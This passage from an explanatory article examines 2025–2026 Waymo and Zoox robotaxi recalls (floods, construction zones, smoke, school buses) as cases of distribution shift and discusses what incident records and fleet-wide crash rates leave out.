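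The word "potentially" leaves some doubt about how fully the software recognised the flood. Detecting water is easier than judging its depth, and a puddle and a flood can look similar from a distance. Perception was partly at fault if the software rated the flood as probably passable, but the fault lay entirely in its choice of action if it rated the flood as probably impassable and drove on anyway. The filing does not include the software's estimate.

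As a first remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on predicting where floods will occur, and it changes the conditions the cars meet without improving how they handle them. When Waymo submitted the filing on 6 May, it was still working on a permanent remedy for the 3,791 vehicles.

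### Closed lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026 in which its cars did not recognise signs that closed a motorway ramp and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes with active construction. Waymo says that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. This could mean that some cars made one error and some the other, that individual cars made both, or that Waymo could not tell. The Bay Area events are therefore not clear cases of either error, whereas those in Phoenix are clear failures of recognition.

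To address both possibilities, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better and to give them more weight against other hazards. Cars now also slow down when the software detects that they may be in such a zone, so uncertain recognition can still trigger a cautious response.

The Phoenix closures were also planned, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo has since changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones. The plans act as an extra input, much as English proficiency did in the census model for Puerto Rico.

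Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed motorway driving on 25 June. Construction zones are common, so the software's training data may well have included some. The particular arrangement of signs and cones may have been new, or the software may have handled familiar arrangements badly.

### Smoke at a fire in Las Vegas

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, drove into the scene of a fire. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says that heavy smoke hid the scene and no cones surrounded it. After entering, the car braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. It reversed with guidance from a remote staff member, and firefighters then put out cones that blocked two of the three lanes.

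Zoox describes the defect as a possible failure to "detect and respond to heavy smoke". The hard braking suggests that the software detected something, but too late. It could have been the smoke itself or a fire engine that became visible only from inside the smoke, but Zoox does not specify which in the filing.

The smoke is a harder case than the fog that test-time adaptation tries to cancel out, because the right response changed along with the inputs. Like fog, smoke changes how known objects look, but it can also be the best available evidence that a car should keep out. A method that cancelled its effect on the image might recognise the vehicles ahead and still drive into the scene.

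Zoox updated all 105 vehicles on 15 July. It found no other event of this kind in its records, but The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to driverless-car companies about multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes. Smoke may be only one of several reasons for such failures.

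### School buses before and after a software fix

A car can also respond wrongly to something its developers know well. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and Waymo designed its software to do the same. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars stopped or started to stop for such buses, then drove on too soon.

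The software includes features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In these incidents, it calculated that the car might be in the way and prioritised moving off over waiting. The features were not new, and Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour.

Although the buses had not changed, something like a distribution shift may have happened inside the software, where the older features began to receive different predictions and no longer responded correctly. A developer can cause this kind of shift by improving one component without updating the one that uses its output.

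Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. It recalled 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 traffic citations but no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software.

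In a later incident, the immediate cause was instead a human error, which defeated the software's precaution of asking for help when uncertain. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The software asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

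In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA kept the total confidential, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

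The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. Waymo dates the first known incident to 22 September 2025, eight weeks before the update was complete. Suppose there were 10 incidents in those eight weeks and 15 in the next 40. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell by 70%, from 1.25 to about 0.4. Fleet size and school holidays would also affect the comparison.

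Even so, the later incidents show that the update did not solve the whole problem. Familiarity with an object does not guarantee the right response, and fixing one cause of an error can leave others in place.

### What incident records leave out

None of these recall filings describes the software's training data, so we cannot tell whether floods, smoke or pickups at an angle were absent from training, rare in it, or common but badly handled. There is some evidence that floods and smoke were not completely new. Waymo's software could detect floodwater, and Zoox describes its update as an improvement to an "existing capability" for smoke, so developers had evidently thought about both hazards before the incidents.

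"Distribution shift" is an analyst's interpretation of these events, while the companies describe wrong predictions, wrong priorities and failures to recognise things. In the five recall filings, the field for the cause is blank or marked as not reported, although the chronologies sometimes partly explain it.

The NTSB describes design rules about goals and earlier positions in the Tempe crash, but does not say how much of the system's behaviour came from training. A hand-written rule can fail in an unexpected situation much as a trained model can, but more training data would not necessarily fix it.

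The accounts also differ in how independent they are of the companies involved. Manufacturers write their own recall filings. The NTSB conducted its own investigation of the Tempe crash, but it relied on data from Uber, and its technical group for the automation report included Uber and Volvo employees.

Incidents become public partly by chance. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its first investigation, cites media reports as the reason. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. Flooded roads have no such cameras, so a car that drives safely through shallow water may never be publicly recorded.

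Companies also do not have to publish every case in which a car handled an unfamiliar scene correctly. Thirteen entries into construction zones would be alarming if Waymo's cars had met 20 closures, but much less so if they had met 20,000. The number of vehicles in a recall does not show how common the error is either, because it includes every car with the affected software, whether or not that car made the error.

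A company could answer some of these questions by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same software and changing one feature of the scene at a time, such as the angle of the pickup or the thickness of the smoke. This would show what the software could not handle, but only the company has the data and software to do it. Uber replayed the Tempe crash with changed software and the same scene, so it tested the repair rather than the original cause.

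### Incidents beside fleet-wide crash rates

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week, as NHTSA noted in a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In December 2025, a Waymo spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (*Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025).

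That is the company's own figure, and a fair comparison would need human drivers on similar roads, at similar times and in similar weather. Even if the figure is accurate, it is compatible with every Waymo incident described above. The towed pickup, the flood and the school buses led to no reported pedestrian injuries, and the construction-zone filing mentions none, so these failures do not raise the pedestrian injury rate, however often they occur.

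A fleet-wide rate can also hide a rare situation that the cars never handle correctly. Suppose cars meet a certain kind of towed vehicle once in every 50 million miles and hit it every time. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would have about two of these collisions a year, which would barely change the total.

Uber's earlier record gave little warning of the Tempe crash. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two, and in one of those it hit a bent bicycle-lane post that stuck out into its lane. None involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

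The incidents are also poor evidence about overall safety. A fleet could occasionally enter a flooded road or a construction zone and still injure fewer people than human drivers do, because most miles involve neither. To judge how well the fleet handles unfamiliar scenes, a regulator would need the number of such encounters as well as the number of failures. For school buses, that means counting every stopped bus the cars met, including those they waited for.
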